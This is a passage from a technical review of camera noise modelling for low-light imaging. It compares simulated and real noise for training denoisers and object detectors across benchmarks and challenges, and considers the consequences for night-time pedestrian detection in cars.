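| Denoiser trained on Gaussian noise | 30.7 | 0.090 | 25.1 |
| Denoiser trained on 2-Shots noise | 33.4 | 0.046 | 26.3 |
| Denoiser trained on Bian and colleagues' model | 33.6 | 0.059 | 26.7 |
| Denoiser trained on recorded dark frames | 34.6 | 0.045 | 28.8 |
| Denoiser trained on Liu and colleagues' model | 36.7 | 0.029 | 31.3 |
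| Direct correction without a denoiser | 41.9 | 0.093 | 34.5 |
| Direct correction, then a denoiser | 46.8 | 0.015 | 38.3 |

All the denoisers in the table use the same network design. A newer design raised the last method's score to 47.6 decibels on raw images.

### Physical modelling or direct correction?

The better noise model clearly helped, but direct correction helped more. Correction alone, without a neural network, scored 5.1 decibels higher than the denoiser trained on Liu and colleagues' model. It also beat the best of the newer designs trained without correction, which reached 38.9 decibels. Networks evidently struggle to learn a fixed pattern that simple subtraction removes.

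PSNR alone overstates the quality of the correction, which leaves the shot noise in place. The correction's LPIPS score was worse than that of any denoiser in the table. Adding a denoising network raised the PSNR by another 4.9 decibels and cut the LPIPS score (lower is better) to a sixth of its previous value.

The comparison between noise models favours Liu and colleagues' model, because it is the only one that includes the sensitivity map they used to make the clean references. The map may also include the darkening that a lens causes towards the corners, which has nothing to do with sensor noise. A denoiser trained without the map could remove all the random noise and still score lower for leaving the map's patterns in the image.

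The researchers measured each part's contribution by leaving it out of the corrected version. Omitting the sensitivity map lowered the PSNR from 46.8 to 40.0 decibels, and omitting the dark count rate lowered it to 45.6. Omitting B lowered it by only 0.06 decibels, so the disputed treatment of afterpulsing and crosstalk hardly affects these scores. Even without the sensitivity map, the corrected version scored 5.3 decibels higher than the best rival, so the map can't explain the whole advantage.

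The results with recorded dark frames support the same conclusion. These frames matched other real dark frames better than any model did, yet the denoiser trained on them scored 2.1 decibels below the one trained on Liu and colleagues' model. Dark frames don't record how unevenly pixels respond to light. No experiment applied the same direct correction to the rival methods, so it is unclear whether the model of the remaining random noise makes any difference.

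On this evidence, developers should measure and remove each camera's fixed patterns before they refine the statistics of the random noise. This correction also requires a physical model, because it uses the binomial formula to undo pile-up. Each camera may need its own calibration, since Bian and colleagues warn that noise parameters can differ even between cameras of the same version. Liu and colleagues assumed stable conditions and did not model temperature, which changes the dark count rate.

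### Single-photon sensors in ranging

Qian and colleagues note that SPADs already have a safety-relevant use in lidar for autonomous driving. A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from how long the reflected light takes to return. *CASPI* describes software that processes these measurements in conditions from less than one photon to strong ambient light.

Lidar measures distance by timing echoes, so an afterpulse 100 nanoseconds after a real echo looks like a second surface 15 metres farther away. Background light can also trigger a pixel before the echo arrives. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a person 30 metres away and return. If background light triggered the pixel once every 200 nanoseconds on average, a sensor that records only the first detection would miss the person's echo on 63% of pulses. Background light is mainly a daytime problem, since there is much less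 of it at night.

Noise models for ordinary images leave out these effects. Liu and colleagues did not model arrival times or timing jitter, the random delay between a photon's arrival and the electrical pulse. Bian and colleagues did not model arrival times either. A good score on either model's images is therefore no evidence that a lidar will measure the distance to a pedestrian correctly.

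## Do denoisers trained on simulated noise remove real noise?

Denoising is the cleanest way to test a noise model. Researchers keep the clean images, network design and training schedule fixed, and change only the noise they add. They run each trained network on real dark images and compare its output with long exposures of the same scenes. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in PSNR between the networks comes from the simulated noise. Detectors are harder to compare this way because their scores also depend on the labels and on which objects are in the images.

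### Adding noise components one at a time

Wei and colleagues tested this in 2020 with images from a Sony A7S2. They took clean photographs from the SID (See-in-the-Dark) collection, divided the pixel values by a random factor between 100 and 300, added simulated noise and multiplied by the same factor. They then trained a U-Net, a common network design for restoring images, to recover the clean photograph from the noisy version. For comparison, they trained the same network on SID's real pairs of short and long exposures.

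The table gives the PSNR in decibels on real images at two exposure ratios.

| Noise in the training images | Ratio 100 | Ratio 300 | Change at ratio 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise only | 36.10 | 30.99 | |
| Shot noise added, as a Gaussian approximation | 37.08 | 31.87 | +0.88 |
| True Poisson shot noise instead | 38.31 | 33.37 | +1.50 |
| Heavy-tailed read noise instead of Gaussian | 39.10 | 35.69 | +2.32 |
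| Row noise added | 39.23 | 36.01 | +0.32 |
| Rounding error added | 39.27 | 36.30 | +0.29 |
| Real pairs | 38.60 | 36.29 | |

At a ratio of 300, modeling the heavy tails of the read noise helped more than any other single step, though the two steps for shot noise together added slightly more, 2.38 decibels. At a ratio of 100, modeling shot noise added 2.21 decibels and modeling the heavy tails only 0.79, so a developer who tested only in moderate darkness might conclude that the tails hardly matter. The typical error at a ratio of 300 fell from 2.8% of the full range in the first row to 1.5% with the full model.

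Replacing the Gaussian approximation with a true Poisson distribution helped more than one would expect, given that the camera's 2 electrons of read noise hide most of the Poisson distribution's skew. A sensor with less read noise would show more of the skew, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The small gain from simulating row noise also needs careful interpretation, because faint stripes change each pixel too little to lower PSNR much, yet they remain after averaging over an area the size of a person.

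Denoisers trained on simulated noise matched those trained on real pairs at an exposure ratio of 300 and beat them at 100, so real pairs do not set an upper limit on performance. SID's Sony images cover only 231 static scenes, whereas a simulation can add fresh noise to a clean image every time the network sees it. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also points out that small shifts in position and brightness between the two exposures of a real pair teach the network differences that aren't noise.

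### Recorded dark frames and calibration errors

Developers can copy read noise from the camera instead of choosing a distribution for it. Zhang and colleagues took patches from ten recorded dark frames per ISO setting and added them, along with Poisson shot noise, to clean images. The patches also contain errors that nobody has thought to model.

Dark frames, however, record noise only as whole numbers. A real camera rounds the sum of signal and noise, but the simulation added noise that the camera had already rounded separately. The researchers fitted smooth distributions to the recorded values and used them to fill in the missing fractions, which raised the score from 44.36 to 45.47 decibels at a ratio of 200. Rounding the noise from Wei and colleagues' model on its own, as in the dark frames, cut that model's score from 45.46 to 42.35 decibels.

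With the fractions restored, the dark frames and the mathematical model scored almost the same on the Sony, but the dark frames scored 0.36 decibels higher on a Nikon D850. In well-lit images, the choice made little difference, and the plain Poisson-Gaussian model scored slightly higher than the more elaborate one.

The same paper contains a striking result on calibration. Using photographs from three phones in SIDD, a widely used collection of phone images, Zhang and colleagues compared training noise from several sources:

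| Training noise | Galaxy S6 Edge | iPhone 7 | Google Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson-Gaussian, with the phone's stored noise profile | 34.64 | 44.58 | 36.65 |
| Real pairs | 44.35 | 55.64 | 44.58 |
| Best learned noise generator | 45.00 | 55.48 | 45.96 |
| Poisson-Gaussian, calibrated by the researchers | 45.38 | 56.71 | 46.48 |
| Recorded dark frames | 45.62 | 56.79 | 46.56 |

Using correct parameters improved denoising by 10 to 12 decibels, and replacing the calibrated formula with real dark frames added at most another 0.24. Earlier papers that reported learned generators beating the Poisson-Gaussian model had taken that model's parameters from the phones' faulty profiles. Bhatt and Kaiser later found similar faults in the iPhone 11 Pro.

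Scores for "the Poisson-Gaussian model" also vary widely between papers. On the same Sony test images at a ratio of 200, it scored 33.81 decibels in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' comparison and 42.84 in one of Zhang and colleagues' tables (43.84 in another). The gap between 33.81 and 42.84 is a nearly threefold difference in typical error for models with the same name. Scores for Wei and colleagues' full model ranged only from about 43.2 to 45.5. Part of the spread comes from scoring, because some researchers multiply each output by whatever single number brings it closest to the reference. In *Noise Synthesis for Low-Light Image Denoising with Diffusion Models* (Lu, Achddou and Süsstrunk, 2025), this correction alone raised a Poisson-Gaussian denoiser's score from 39.00 to 41.00 decibels. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons between papers.

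### Learned noise generators

A noise generator is a network that learns to imitate a camera's noise from examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the Poisson formula for shot noise and used a generator for the rest, training it against a second network that learned to distinguish generated noise from real noise. Keeping the formula seems to have helped, because when the generator had to produce the shot noise as well, the resulting denoiser's PSNR fell from 36.03 to 33.05 decibels on SID images at a ratio of 300.

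Lu and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random values into camera noise in small steps. One part of their network processes each pixel separately, as shot noise requires, and another uses neighbouring pixels. The network also receives each pixel's position, so it can learn patterns fixed to the sensor. The standard training schedule made the generated noise too weak, so the researchers changed it to correct the variance.

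Both generators learn from real pairs of noisy and clean images, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. But they can produce more training data from a small set of pairs. *Dancing Under the Stars* (2022) describes a generator trained on bursts of still images from one camera, then used to create noise for training a video denoiser. Recording matching clean and noisy videos of moving objects would have been impractical.

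A generator can also learn quirks specific to its training images. Lu and colleagues' generator, trained on SID's Sony images, scored 1.9 decibels higher than Wei and colleagues' model on SID's test images at a ratio of 300. On another collection from the same camera model, at a ratio of 200, it scored 1.8 decibels lower. A developer who had tested only on SID would have picked the worse method for the second collection.

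### Two captures per setting

Full calibration takes work. Zeng records evenly lit images and dark frames at both the shortest exposure and long exposures, then calibrates every pixel. *2-Shots in the Dark* (Lu, Achddou and Süsstrunk, 2025) reduced the requirement to one noisy image and one dark frame for each ISO setting.

The program takes the strength of the shot noise from the noisy image and the rest of the noise from the dark frame, using steps that the paper's 2026 supplement calls spectral sampling and histogram matching. In spectral sampling, it draws new noise from the dark frame's Fourier spectrum, so the noise can contain stripes without repeating those in the dark frame. In histogram matching, it adjusts the new values towards the dark frame's distribution. Liu and colleagues, who adapted the method to their SPAD camera, describe a further step that adds back the dark frame's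 smooth shading and each colour's average offset.

In a comparison by Mohammadi and colleagues, this method matched the scores of methods that take much more work. But a developer still can't separate a fine fixed pattern from random noise with one dark frame, and has to train a new denoiser for each camera.

### From one camera to another

Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison also provides the best evidence on what happens when the camera changes. All scores in the table are for real images at a ratio of 200, and all the clean training images came from the Sony. Only Wei and colleagues' model was calibrated for the Nikon. The other methods that rely on recordings used the denoisers trained for the Sony.

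| Source of training noise | Recordings needed from the camera | Sony A7S2 | Nikon D850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | Short and long exposures of many scenes | 42.45 | 39.44 |
| Wei and colleagues' model | Evenly lit images and dark frames | 43.42 | 40.36 |
| Dark frames (Zhang and colleagues) | Evenly lit images and ten dark frames per ISO setting | 44.38 | 39.60 |
| Generator by Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Real pairs | 43.91 | 39.41 |
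| Diffusion generator (Lu and colleagues) | Real pairs | 45.11 | 39.08 |
| Two captures (Lu and colleagues) | One noisy image and one dark frame per ISO setting | 44.89 | 39.86 |
| Poisson-Gaussian, broad range of settings | None | 38.20 | 39.71 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues' method | None | 43.85 | 42.82 |

The two columns use different images, so scores can only be compared fairly within a column. The diffusion generator came first on the Sony, almost 7 decibels ahead of the uncalibrated Poisson-Gaussian model, which came last. On the Nikon, the diffusion generator came last, 0.6 decibels behind the uncalibrated model. The more closely a method fits one camera's noise, the less its score on that camera predicts its score on another.

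Part of the drop occurs because the two generators and the two-capture method subtract a dark reference on the Sony, and none was available for the Nikon. Zhang and colleagues reached 40.35 decibels in their own test, using dark frames from the Nikon. Mohammadi and colleagues' method did best on the Nikon because it estimates the black-level error from each image.

Calibrating simulated noise on one camera can still improve denoising on another. When Mohammadi and colleagues replaced their broad noise settings with ones calibrated on the Sony, their score on the Nikon rose from 42.82 to 43.22. Drawing each noise setting separately can produce combinations of read noise and row noise that no camera has.

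A more detailed noise model does not always give better results, even when it is carefully calibrated. Wei and colleagues tested two Canon cameras at two exposure ratios each, and in three of the four tests a signal-dependent Gaussian model beat their full model by 0.24 to 0.32 decibels. By SSIM, a score that compares local structure, the full model was equal or better in all four. Modeling the noise's heavy tails, which helped so much on the Sony, apparently helped little on the Canons.

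*Lighting Every Darkness in Two Pairs* reports that strong digital gain widens the gap between simulated and real noise. Digital gain is the multiplication that brightens an image after capture. The paper proposes training the network on simulated noise, then adjusting it with a few real image pairs from the target camera.

Test collections don't show how temperature affects denoising, because the people who make them try to keep it constant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues waited one to two seconds between photographs so that the sensor could cool. That is good practice for comparing noise models, but a car camera running at 80 °C has no such pauses. We therefore can't tell from a high score on a cool sensor how much real noise the same denoiser would remove on a hot one.

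### The AIM 2025 challenge

The *AIM 2025 Challenge on Real-World RAW Image Denoising* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a public competition, tested simulated noise on a larger scale. Teams trained denoisers with simulated noise, and the organisers scored them on real dark images. The report's abstract refers to five cameras, but its data description lists four: the Sony A7R IV, A6700 and ZV-E10M2, and the Canon 70D. The organisers' web page, Sony Research's *Real-World RAW Denoising Challenge* (2025), lists the same four.

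Each camera photographed ten indoor scenes with clean long exposures as references and 40 scenes, mostly outdoors, without references. The final test used five of the scenes with references and 30 of those without. Teams could train on any clean images, and they received the measured gain of every camera and 50 dark frames per ISO setting. Networks had to be small, with at most 15 million adjustable parameters, and teams could not combine several models.

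The final ranking averaged each team's places on five scores. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare the output with a reference. The other two, ARNIQA and TOPIQ, are networks that estimate quality from the output alone.

| Team | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | Place on PSNR and SSIM | Place on the other three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 41.90 | 0.231 | 1 | 3 |
| IPIU-LAB | 41.59 | 0.243 | 2 | 1 |
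| VMCL-ISP | 41.15 | 0.244 | 6 | 2 |
| HIT-IIL | 41.52 | 0.230 | 3 | 6 |
| DIPLab | 41.23 | 0.218 | 4 | 4 |

The top two teams tied on average rank, and MR-CAS won because it was ahead on three of the five measures. The seven ranked entries were within 1.1 decibels of each other in PSNR. VMCL-ISP came third overall although it was sixth on both PSNR and SSIM, so the ranking depends heavily on which measures of image quality are used.

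All five teams in the table used clean Sony photographs from SID, and three built their noise from the recorded dark frames. Most entries started from NAFNet, and the organisers concluded that better data and training helped more than changes to the network. HIT-IIL took another 1,200 clean photographs and discarded the worst fifth. VMCL-ISP first removed the remaining noise from SID's "clean" images. MR-CAS added two other collections, one of which includes images from a Canon 70D, a camera used in the test.

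VMCL-ISP also compared noise models on the validation images, using the same network for each. The network reached a PSNR of 42.64 decibels with recorded dark frames, 42.59 with a model that combines physics and learning, and 42.69 with a mixture of the two. With good calibration data, the choice between these methods hardly affects PSNR. The team's results were worse, at 41.1 to 42.2 decibels, when it used the calibrated noise parameters to convert each image to a standard form before denoising. The team attributes this to differences between calibration and test conditions.

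The challenge is good evidence that simulated noise can train one denoiser for several cameras. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cameras, since the teams had dark frames from every camera in the test. The organisers also didn't publish a score for a network trained on real pairs, so the results don't show whether training on simulated noise matched or beat training on real pairs.

### How clean are the clean references?

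PSNR measures how closely an image matches a reference, and references contain errors too. SID's long exposures contain some noise. *CARD* (2025) describes tests on a machine-vision camera that use an image at the lowest gain in place of a clean one. For the *AIM 2025 Low-light RAW Video Denoising Challenge* (2025), a separate competition with 14 sensors, the organisers combined bursts of 200 photographs for training and 500 for testing. Combining even 500 photographs leaves any fixed pattern and black-level error in place.

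SIDD has a more systematic fault, which Plötz and Roth criticised in earlier collections. Its makers clipped negative values before averaging, so the darkest areas came out too bright. White balance then multiplies the colour channels by different amounts and turns the excess purple. Mohammadi and colleagues averaged first and clipped afterwards, which removed most of the tint. A denoiser trained on the original references had learned to produce purple shadows, while one trained on independent simulated noise got the colours right, which would lower its score against the original references.

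This error should favour training on real pairs in Zhang and colleagues' phone experiment, because a network trained on SIDD's references can learn their tint. It therefore can't explain why training on real pairs gave worse results there than training on calibrated noise.

Other errors affect the noisy image in each pair. VMCL-ISP found stripes from flickering lamps in some of the challenge's short exposures. It also found patterns from an overheated sensor in some of the challenge's dark frames, and these patterns were absent from the test scenes. Wei and colleagues avoided flicker by scoring only indoor scenes in natural light. Paired scenes must also be static, so these tests contain no walking pedestrians or passing headlights.

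### Erased and invented objects

A denoiser can erase a distant person, or add one to an empty road, and barely lower the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). The VMCL-ISP comparison gives a milder, real example, in which two methods made different errors but their scores differed by only 0.05 decibels. Training on recorded dark frames produced clean images but often smoothed away faint texture, while the model that combines physics and learning kept fine detail but sometimes left noise or false structure.

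The usual training methods tend to make denoisers erase faint objects. Lu and colleagues note that a denoiser trained to minimise squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. A noisier input has more possible clean images, so the output is smoother. Suppose a dark patch has an 80% chance of being empty road at 4 electrons and a 20% chance of being a person at 6. The average is 4.4 electrons, so the person's contrast with the road falls from 2 electrons to 0.4. Wei and colleagues, like several AIM teams, minimised absolute error instead, for which the best output is the median, in this case 4 electrons, so the person disappears completely.

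Sharper-looking output isn't necessarily safer. MR-CAS hid squares of 16 × 16 pixels in half of its training images so that the network would learn to use the surrounding pixels. This may have helped the team win, but it also rewards the network for filling in plausible content where it has no data. ARNIQA and TOPIQ score the output without a reference image, so they can't penalise it for leaving out a person. They were the only scores the AIM challenge used for outdoor scenes, which are the closest to car camera images.

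To test whether a denoiser erases real objects, researchers could photograph the same dark scene many times, with and without a faint target of known contrast, and count how often the target is visible after denoising. The images without the target would show how often the denoiser creates a false one.

### Denoising before detection

Li, Li and colleagues expect their challenge to influence night-time autonomous driving, but they scored the denoised images, as Wei, Zhang, Lu, Mohammadi and their colleagues did. None of these scores measures whether a detector finds more people after denoising.

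Denoising may help a detector trained in daylight, since it makes a dark image look more like the ones the detector was trained on. It also lets developers improve detection at night without labelling any dark images. But a denoiser can't add information about the scene that the noisy image lacks. A detector trained on enough noisy images could also learn whatever the denoiser has learned about how roads and people usually look, so denoising may not help that detector.

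A denoiser also has to output a single version of the scene. In the dark patch example, a detector working on the noisy image could report a person with 20% confidence, and a car might reasonably slow down. If the denoiser has already replaced the patch with empty road, the detector receives no sign that a person might be there.

The choice of detector can determine the result of such an experiment. A detector trained only on daylight images gives denoising an advantage because noisy images differ from its training data, and one trained on noisy images may do badly on denoised images for the same reason. A fair comparison would train one detector on real noisy images and another on denoised versions of those images, with the same labels and total computation. It would then measure how many people each detector misses at the same false-alarm rate, separately for each range of electrons per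 pixel.

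## Do detectors and classifiers trained on simulated noise recognise objects in real dark images?

Detectors and classifiers trained on simulated noise do recognise objects in real dark images, at least in still scenes. In the most direct comparison, detectors trained on simulated dark images scored 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points lower on real dark images than the same networks trained on real ones. But a single camera took all the test images, and none of the labelled objects were people.

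Few experiments measure how much accuracy a network trained on simulated dark images loses on real ones. Many studies instead use simulated images for both training and testing, or real images for both.

### Photographs of a screen

In 2020, Gnanasambandam and Chan claimed to be the first to classify real images at 1 photon per pixel or less. They trained VGG-16, a standard classifier, to distinguish ten kinds of animal, using about 9,000 ImageNet pictures with simulated Poisson shot noise, Gaussian read noise and rounding. They matched the noise settings to the real sensors and multiplied each training image by a random pattern of pixel sensitivities.

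They then photographed pictures of animals displayed on a screen, using a photon-counting quanta image sensor and a conventional camera. The real test set had 150 captures, 30 at each of five light levels. The classifier was more accurate with the photon-counting sensor, and it beat a rival method that trains a denoiser and a classifier together. Both rankings matched those from simulated tests. The paper plots accuracy on the real captures as curves, but the percentages in its text, such as 62.7% at 1 photon per pixel, come from simulated images of dog breeds.

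Gnanasambandam and Chan did not train a classifier on real captures, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy was lost by training on simulated noise. The test also used only 30 images per light level. If the true accuracy is 80%, the score on 30 random images will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

Recognising an animal in a picture on a screen is much easier than recognising objects on a street at night, because the classifier doesn't have to locate the animal and there are no headlights thousands of times brighter than the rest of the scene. The exposures were 75 microseconds for the photon-counting sensor and 250 for the conventional one, too short for heat to add many electrons or for movement to cause much blur. The random sensitivity patterns probably made little difference either, since uneven response matters mainly in bright images.

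In *Photon-Limited Object Detection using Non-local Feature Matching and Knowledge Distillation*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2021) adapted Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, to combine up to eight frames. They trained it on ordinary photographs with simulated Poisson-Gaussian noise, and shifted parts of each picture by 7 to 35 pixels over the eight frames to imitate movement. They report that the detector works on real images from a 16-megapixel quanta sensor at 1 photon per pixel or less. The abstract gives a mean average precision of more than 50% at 1 photon per pixel, but does not separate simulated from real test images.

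The simulation drew new noise for every frame, but a real sensor also has a fixed noise pattern that repeats across frames. The detector combines frames by searching them for similar features, so it could match this pattern instead of the object. At 0.25 photons per pixel, the training method raised the share of correct matches from 53% to 69%, but that test used two independent draws of simulated noise, so it could not have revealed this error.

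### Simulated and real training on the same scenes

*Crafting Object Detection in Very Low Light* (Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOD, a collection of real dark images for testing detectors. *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes LOD as 2,230 raw images from a Canon 5D Mark IV, with eight classes of object. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) introduced LIS, which has the same number of images and classes and comes from the same camera model. The two collections are probably the same photographs with different labels, so good results on both should not count as independent confirmations.

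For each scene in LIS, the researchers put the camera on a tripod and took one long exposure and one that was typically 10 to 100 times shorter. This let them train one detector on simulated dark versions of 1,561 scenes and another on real dark images of the same scenes, with the same labels, and test both on real dark images of 669 other scenes.

The network was Mask R-CNN, which outlines objects as well as drawing boxes around them. To simulate darkness, the researchers converted finished pictures back to approximate raw images and added shot noise, read noise, stripes and rounding error. They also tested each step on its own and repeated the experiment with COCO, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The table gives the average precision of the boxes on the real dark images.

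| Preparation of the training pictures | COCO pictures | Long exposures from LIS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 36.6 |
| Converted to raw | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| Noise added | 31.0 | 40.6 |
| Converted to raw, then noise added | 34.4 | 45.2 |
| Real dark raw images instead | | 46.1 |

On the LIS images, simulation closed about nine tenths of the gap between training on well-lit images and training on real dark ones. The two steps added 8.6 points together, more than the 7.0 points they added separately, which makes sense because the noise model describes raw images rather than finished ones.

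The remaining gap of 0.9 points is the smallest the paper reports. The gap was 2.0 points with a larger version of the network and 2.3 with a version designed to resist noise, so better networks apparently gain more from real dark images.

Even these gaps are small compared with other effects in the same experiments. A detector trained and tested on well-lit raw images scored 52.8%, so darkness lowered the score by 6.7 points even with real training data. A detector trained and tested on real dark JPEGs scored 42.9%, below the 45.2% that the detector trained on simulated noise scored on raw images.

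The choice of clean pictures mattered more than any of this. Training on COCO gave a score 10.8 points lower than training on LIS pictures prepared the same way. Photographs from the internet differ from the LIS scenes in their subjects, viewpoints and cameras, and no noise model can correct that. The researchers also divided LIS at random, so similar places may appear in both the training and the test images, which would raise the scores in the right-hand column. A carmaker's situation is closer to the COCO experiment if it starts from daylight photographs of other streets.

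Yoshimura and colleagues report that recognition accuracy doubled in difficult conditions, but those conditions include blurred and high-contrast scenes as well as dark ones, so the result does not measure the value of a noise model alone.

### Noise fitted to the test footage

*Instance Segmentation in the Dark* compares training with and without noise, but a developer also needs to know how detailed the noise model has to be. Lin, Morris and colleagues tested this in *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025), using YOLOv11n, a small, fast detector. They darkened COCO pictures, added noise from one of four models and trained a separate detector on each version. They then tested the detectors on real video frames that a Sony camera had recorded at its highest ISO setting.

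| Training noise | Average precision | Average precision at an overlap of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equally strong everywhere | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Poisson-Gaussian | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| Starlight generator | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 29.9 | 32.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of 62% is relative to the plain Gaussian noise. Compared with the Poisson-Gaussian model, the improvement is 19%.

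A more detailed noise model did not help by itself. The Starlight generator, from *Dancing Under the Stars*, includes stripes and other patterns that the Poisson-Gaussian model lacks, yet its score was almost the same. Lin and colleagues' model also includes stripes and repeating patterns, but a network sets their strength from real noisy footage, which in this experiment came from the test collection. If the researchers did not fit the Poisson-Gaussian settings to the same footage, the 4.7-point advantage may come from better calibration rather than the extra kinds of noise. Calibration had a similarly large effect on denoisers in Zhang and colleagues' phone experiment.

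The similarity between simulated and real noise is also a poor predictor of how well a detector will perform. On a separate set of phone images, Lin and colleagues measured the difference between simulated and real noise as 0.36 for the Poisson-Gaussian model and 0.44 for Starlight. Yet detectors trained with either model performed equally well.

The test was small. Lin and colleagues labelled it by running an ordinary YOLOv11n on clean recordings of 20 scenes and treating its boxes as the truth. They dropped four scenes in which it found nothing, though these could have shown how often each detector reports objects that aren't there. In one of the remaining scenes YOLOv11n missed four bowls, so a detector that found them in the dark would be penalised for false alarms.

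The labels may also explain why the scores hardly fall when the test requires more precise boxes, since a YOLOv11n detector tends to place its boxes where another YOLOv11n does. The best detector scored 32.3% at an overlap of 0.50 and 31.3% at 0.75, whereas the Mask R-CNN trained on simulated LIS images fell from 67.1% to 50.2%.

With only 16 scenes, one or two could account for the 4.7-point gap between the best model and the Poisson-Gaussian one. If every scene counted equally, going from complete failure to complete success in a single scene would raise the average by 6 points. Lin and colleagues also did not train a detector on real dark images, so it is unclear how far 29.9% falls short of what the network could achieve.

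### Does better denoising lead to better detection?

Wei and colleagues tested this in 2021 by placing denoisers in front of ready-made vision networks. They used simulated noise only to train the denoisers. The vision networks, which estimated depth and motion and detected objects, had no special training for the dark. The depth and detection tests used real Sony images from the SID collection, and the motion test used real scenes in which they had moved objects between exposures. They treated each network's output on long exposures as the truth.

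| Denoiser | Depth error | Motion error in pixels | Objects detected per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 22.4 | 1.55 |
| BM3D, a method without neural networks | 0.121 | 15.5 | 2.50 |
| Trained on Gaussian approximation of Poisson-Gaussian noise | 0.122 | 14.6 | 3.17 |
| Trained on real pairs | 0.091 | 10.4 | 3.23 |
| Trained on Wei and colleagues' full noise model | 0.086 | 8.5 | 3.43 |
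| Long exposure instead | 0 | 0 | 4.23 |

Denoising with the full model recovered 70% of the detections lost in the dark, compared with 61% for the simpler model. The full model's PSNR was more than 4 decibels higher than the simpler model's in the group's 2020 test at an exposure ratio of 300, but here it increased the number of detected objects by only 8%. It also reduced the depth error by 30% and the motion error by 42% relative to the simpler model.

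Leftover stripes or blotches may affect depth and motion networks more than detectors, because those networks must estimate a value at every pixel, so any flaw directly affects their scores. Stripes also change from frame to frame, which may look like movement. A detector can still recognise a chair with a few faint stripes across it. However, the number of objects detected is a crude score, because if a denoiser turns noise into something that looks like a chair, the false detection either raises the count or goes unrecorded.

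Guo and colleagues found no such benefit when the detector itself had learned from dark images. They trained RetinaNet, another standard detector, on real raw images from LOD and from NOD, a collection of night images from two cameras. With a separate denoising network in front, the detector scored lower than with ordinary image processing on every camera:

| Test images | Ordinary processing | Denoising network first | Dark-ISP |
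|---|---|---|---|
| LOD, Canon | 67.3 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| NOD, Sony | 28.3 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| NOD, Nikon | 27.4 | 22.2 | 29.9 |

Guo and colleagues trained Dark-ISP, their own small processing network, together with the detector. It adjusts colours and brightens dark tones but does not try to produce a clean picture. They conclude that making raw images resemble the pictures a detector first learned from matters more than removing the noise. They also built a simulated dark collection from COCO, but trained and tested on it separately from the real images, so their scores do not show whether simulated training works on real images. They scored LOD and NOD with different methods, so the higher LOD scores don't mean that the Canon images were easier.

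The two results are consistent if denoising mainly helps detectors that have never seen noise. Gnanasambandam and Chan found the same in simulated tests at 0.25 photons per pixel, where retraining the classifier gave 52.1% accuracy and adding a denoiser before an unchanged classifier gave 35.6%. *AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It used an unchanged pre-trained detector and found that sharpening or blurring dark LOD images could help greatly, while denoising did not help much. LOD may not be dark enough for denoising to matter as much as it does on SID, where the exposure ratio reaches 300.

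A denoiser can also change what a detector reports. Lin and colleagues filmed a horse after sunset, and an ordinary YOLOv11n could not detect it in the noisy video. It detected the horse after denoising by a network trained on noise from their own model and, with less confidence, by one trained on Poisson-Gaussian noise. With a denoiser trained on Starlight noise, it reported a cow, and with one trained on plain Gaussian noise, it reported both a cow and a horse. One example can't establish which noise model is best, but it shows that a detector can still be wrong when the denoised image looks cleaner.

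Another objection, raised by Hong and colleagues, is that enhancing images before detection adds substantially to the computation, which matters in a car that has to react within a fraction of a second. On this evidence, a developer who can retrain the detector should do that before adding a denoiser, and should choose a noise model by its detection score rather than its PSNR.

### Why stripes can do more harm than stronger noise

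Detectors can tolerate a moderate error in the strength of simulated noise because their filters combine many pixels. They are more vulnerable to errors that many pixels share, such as stripes.

A detector might have a filter that responds to horizontal edges, such as the roof of a car. The filter averages a strip 32 pixels wide and 4 pixels tall, then subtracts the average of an identical strip just below. With 4 electrons of signal and 2 electrons of read noise per pixel, independent noise gives this difference a typical error of 0.35 electrons. If training on simulated noise has set the filter's threshold at four times that error, or 1.41 electrons, such noise alone will rarely trigger it. The table shows what happens if the real camera differs from the simulation.

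| Difference from the simulation | Error at one pixel | Error of the filter | False edges from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 0.35 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Read noise 10% stronger | 2.97 | 0.37 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Row noise of 0.5 electrons | 2.87 | 0.50 | 1 in 430 |

The row noise multiplies the number of false edges by more than 70, whereas the stronger read noise only doubles it, even though the read noise looks like the bigger problem at a single pixel. The row noise would cancel completely in a filter for vertical edges, so a detector trained without row noise might work well on upright shapes and fail on horizontal ones.

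A real detector combines thousands of filters and can learn to ignore stripes if its training images contain them. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* trained its network to respond similarly, in its internal layers, to clean and noisy versions of the same picture, which raised the box score from 47.3% to 48.0%. The network can learn to ignore only the kinds of noise in the simulation.

The network's design also affects performance. The standard Mask R-CNN shrinks its internal maps by keeping one value in four, so it can't use the discarded values to average out noise. Replacing this step with an adjustable average of neighbouring values raised the score from 45.2% to 46.4%. Averaging is much less effective against striped noise.

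Filters like these cancel a constant offset, but an offset that differs between colours may tint shadows in a way that was absent from the training images. Wang and colleagues let a program choose the processing steps that most improved detection, and in low light it often removed all colour. They do not attribute this to black-level error, but a detector that works without colour should be less sensitive to a tint.

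There is also a limit to how much rounding a model can tolerate. When *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* trained and tested on real dark images with fewer bits, going from 14 bits to 10 reduced the box score by only 0.2 points, while going to 8 bits reduced it by 3.4.

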